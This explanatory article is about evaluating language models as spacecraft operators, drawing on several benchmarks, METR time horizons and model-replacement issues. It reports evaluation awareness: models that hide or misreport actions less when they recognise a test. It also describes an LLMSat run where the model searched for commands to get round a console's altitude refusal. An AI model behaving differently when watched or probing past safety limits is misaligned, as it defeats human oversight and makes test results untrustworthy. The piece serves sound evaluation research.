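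A plan can be valid but of little use. One kind of problem requires pairs of photographs that can be combined into a three-dimensional view. Kimi K2.6's plans passed every validity check, but many of the photographs didn't form usable pairs, and it scored 0.25 where the best specialised programs averaged 96. The system built on Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes solved a problem it had made up instead of the one it was given. Some failures also occurred because the instructions were ambiguous about which side of the satellite's track a positive angle referred to, which human engineers could have asked about. The models were solving planning problems and could consult a checker, so the results show little about how they would handle a failing spacecraft.

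*AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts correctly on earlier events, as a long mission requires. Each of its 2,240 simulated tasks begins with a history of 30 exchanges. For example, the log may show that a supply line is connected, or only that somebody planned to connect it, and the model has to decide whether to disconnect the line before stowing it. Other tasks present orders and cancellations out of sequence, or cut off contact with the ground and check whether the model still follows valid instructions.

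The study compared several ways of storing the history. Within one continuous session, a simple search through past records did about as well as three more elaborate memory systems. After a restart, one of those systems, Mem0, scored 12.25 points higher than the search. Spacecraft computers do restart, as Perseverance's did mid-drive, so a test that never interrupts the session could lead a team to choose the wrong design. The memory systems also helped more with remembering instructions than with tracking the state of equipment or saving energy for later, both of which an unsupervised spacecraft must do constantly.

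### Sixteen hours or three

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a scale that shows how large the gap between a model's ability and its reliability can be. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. This horizon does not measure how long the model can work unattended.

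In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks too limited to measure longer horizons reliably. A headline based on this estimate that says AI can do two days' work describes jobs that the model fails about half the time. At 80% success, the model's horizon was only about three hours.

A mission needs a success rate above 80%. A curve of the usual shape through the 50% and 80% points gives 95% success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of under four minutes. This is an extrapolation, and a few badly written tasks could distort the top of the curve. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 95% and 99% times are even shorter. All these figures are for software tasks, and nobody can convert them into the length of mission that a model could run.

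### When the model recognises the test

Earlier mission software ran the same way whether or not it was being tested, but a language model may infer from its instructions that it is in a test and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured how often models mention that they might be under evaluation in the reasoning they write before they answer. The share of cases rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. The researchers also found evidence that recognising a test changed what models did. Models hid or misreported their actions less often when their reasoning included the idea of a test, and more often when the researchers had removed that idea. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its safety tests and behaved unusually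 well in them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the network associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests.

Suppose a model's written reasoning mentions testing in half of its simulated missions, and the model breaks a flight rule in 1% of those missions and 6% of the others. Testers will measure an overall rate of 3.5%. If the model never treats a real flight as a test, its rate in flight may be 6%, and running more simulations won't correct the estimate. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so its written reasoning may not identify every affected simulation.

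Conversely, a real emergency near Saturn may look so much like an exercise that the model treats it as one. Testers can look for both effects by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of simulation, such as round numbers and tidy logs, and by using real telemetry where they have it. If the results differ, the success rate in simulation cannot be applied directly to the mission.

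Some agents under test in 2026 acted outside the scope they had been given, so testers have to measure whether agents stay within their authority as well as whether they succeed. *LLMSat* already shows how a simple score can miss attempts to exceed that authority. Maranto built the console to refuse any manoeuvre that would take the spacecraft below 50 kilometres, and in every run of the impossible mission the model looked for other commands that might get round the refusal. In one run it tried several times to go lower and only the console stopped it, but the run still counted as a success because the model eventually reported that it could not land.

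### Replacing the model

AI companies release new models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones. A spacecraft that carries its own copy of a model can keep it, but after a ten-year journey that model would be at least ten years old. A team on the ground that uses a model through a company's service may have no choice about when the model changes.

A model that performs better on average can still be worse for the mission. Suppose the old model passes 280 of 300 scenarios and the new one passes 288. The new model may pass 15 scenarios that the old one failed and fail seven that the old one passed. If one of those seven is an engine failure on arrival, the agency might reasonably keep the old model. The team has to compare the models scenario by scenario, with several runs of each, because some of the changes will be due to chance.

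Instructions tuned for one model may not suit the next. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues got worse results with other models they could train, including a version of the generally more capable GPT-4, than with GPT-3.5. In *Butter-Bench*, a Gemini model trained for robots succeeded in 27% of attempts and the general one in 40%, but with only 30 attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

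### Broad knowledge and cheap tests

Supporters of language models as operators argue that scripted software fails in situations its scripts don't cover. The software on ispace's first lander had a rule for a sudden jump in altitude but could not account for the lander having just crossed a crater rim. A language model has been trained on text about crater rims, altimeters and lunar landings, and might connect them. Maranto similarly claims that such broad knowledge would help a spacecraft respond to cases outside its planned operations.

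The experiments support part of this. The best systems in *AstroAgentBench* handled seven quite different kinds of problem without a ready-made planner for any of them, which no earlier mission planner was built to do. In *LLMSat*, the model guessed the format of unfamiliar commands and used the error messages to correct its mistakes. When the autopilot left the low point of the orbit at 100.2 kilometres, just above the limit, the model ordered a second burn.

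None of this shows that a model would have saved the ispace lander. Maranto injected no faults and so did not test the claim about surprises. The closest thing to a surprise in *Butter-Bench* was the customer who had moved, and all six models failed in every attempt. Newer models may well do better. An agency could find out by giving a language model and a conventional planner the same stand-in surprises and counting how often each saved the mission or made things worse.

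The argument that automated tests save time and labour is stronger. A computer can score all of *AstroMemBench*'s tasks without human judges, so a team can repeat them whenever it changes the model or its instructions. With *AstroAgentBench*'s limit of two hours per problem, 299 problems would take one computer up to 25 days, or 100 computers about six hours. These savings disappear when the simulator is slow or a person has to reset the test. The Kerbal game can't run faster than real time or fly many missions in parallel, and someone has to return the butter to its starting place after every run with the robot. Large numbers of automated tests also repeat any mistakes their writers made.

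Engineers can avoid much of the problem by using the model only before launch. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a language model that develops and improves spacecraft controllers on the ground but never commands the vehicle. The system measures how much results vary by chance, repeats promising experiments with different random starting values, and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which helped. The finished controller doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt or change when the company releases a new model, so engineers can test it like any other flight software. However, the spacecraft can't use the language model's general knowledge to handle surprises in flight.
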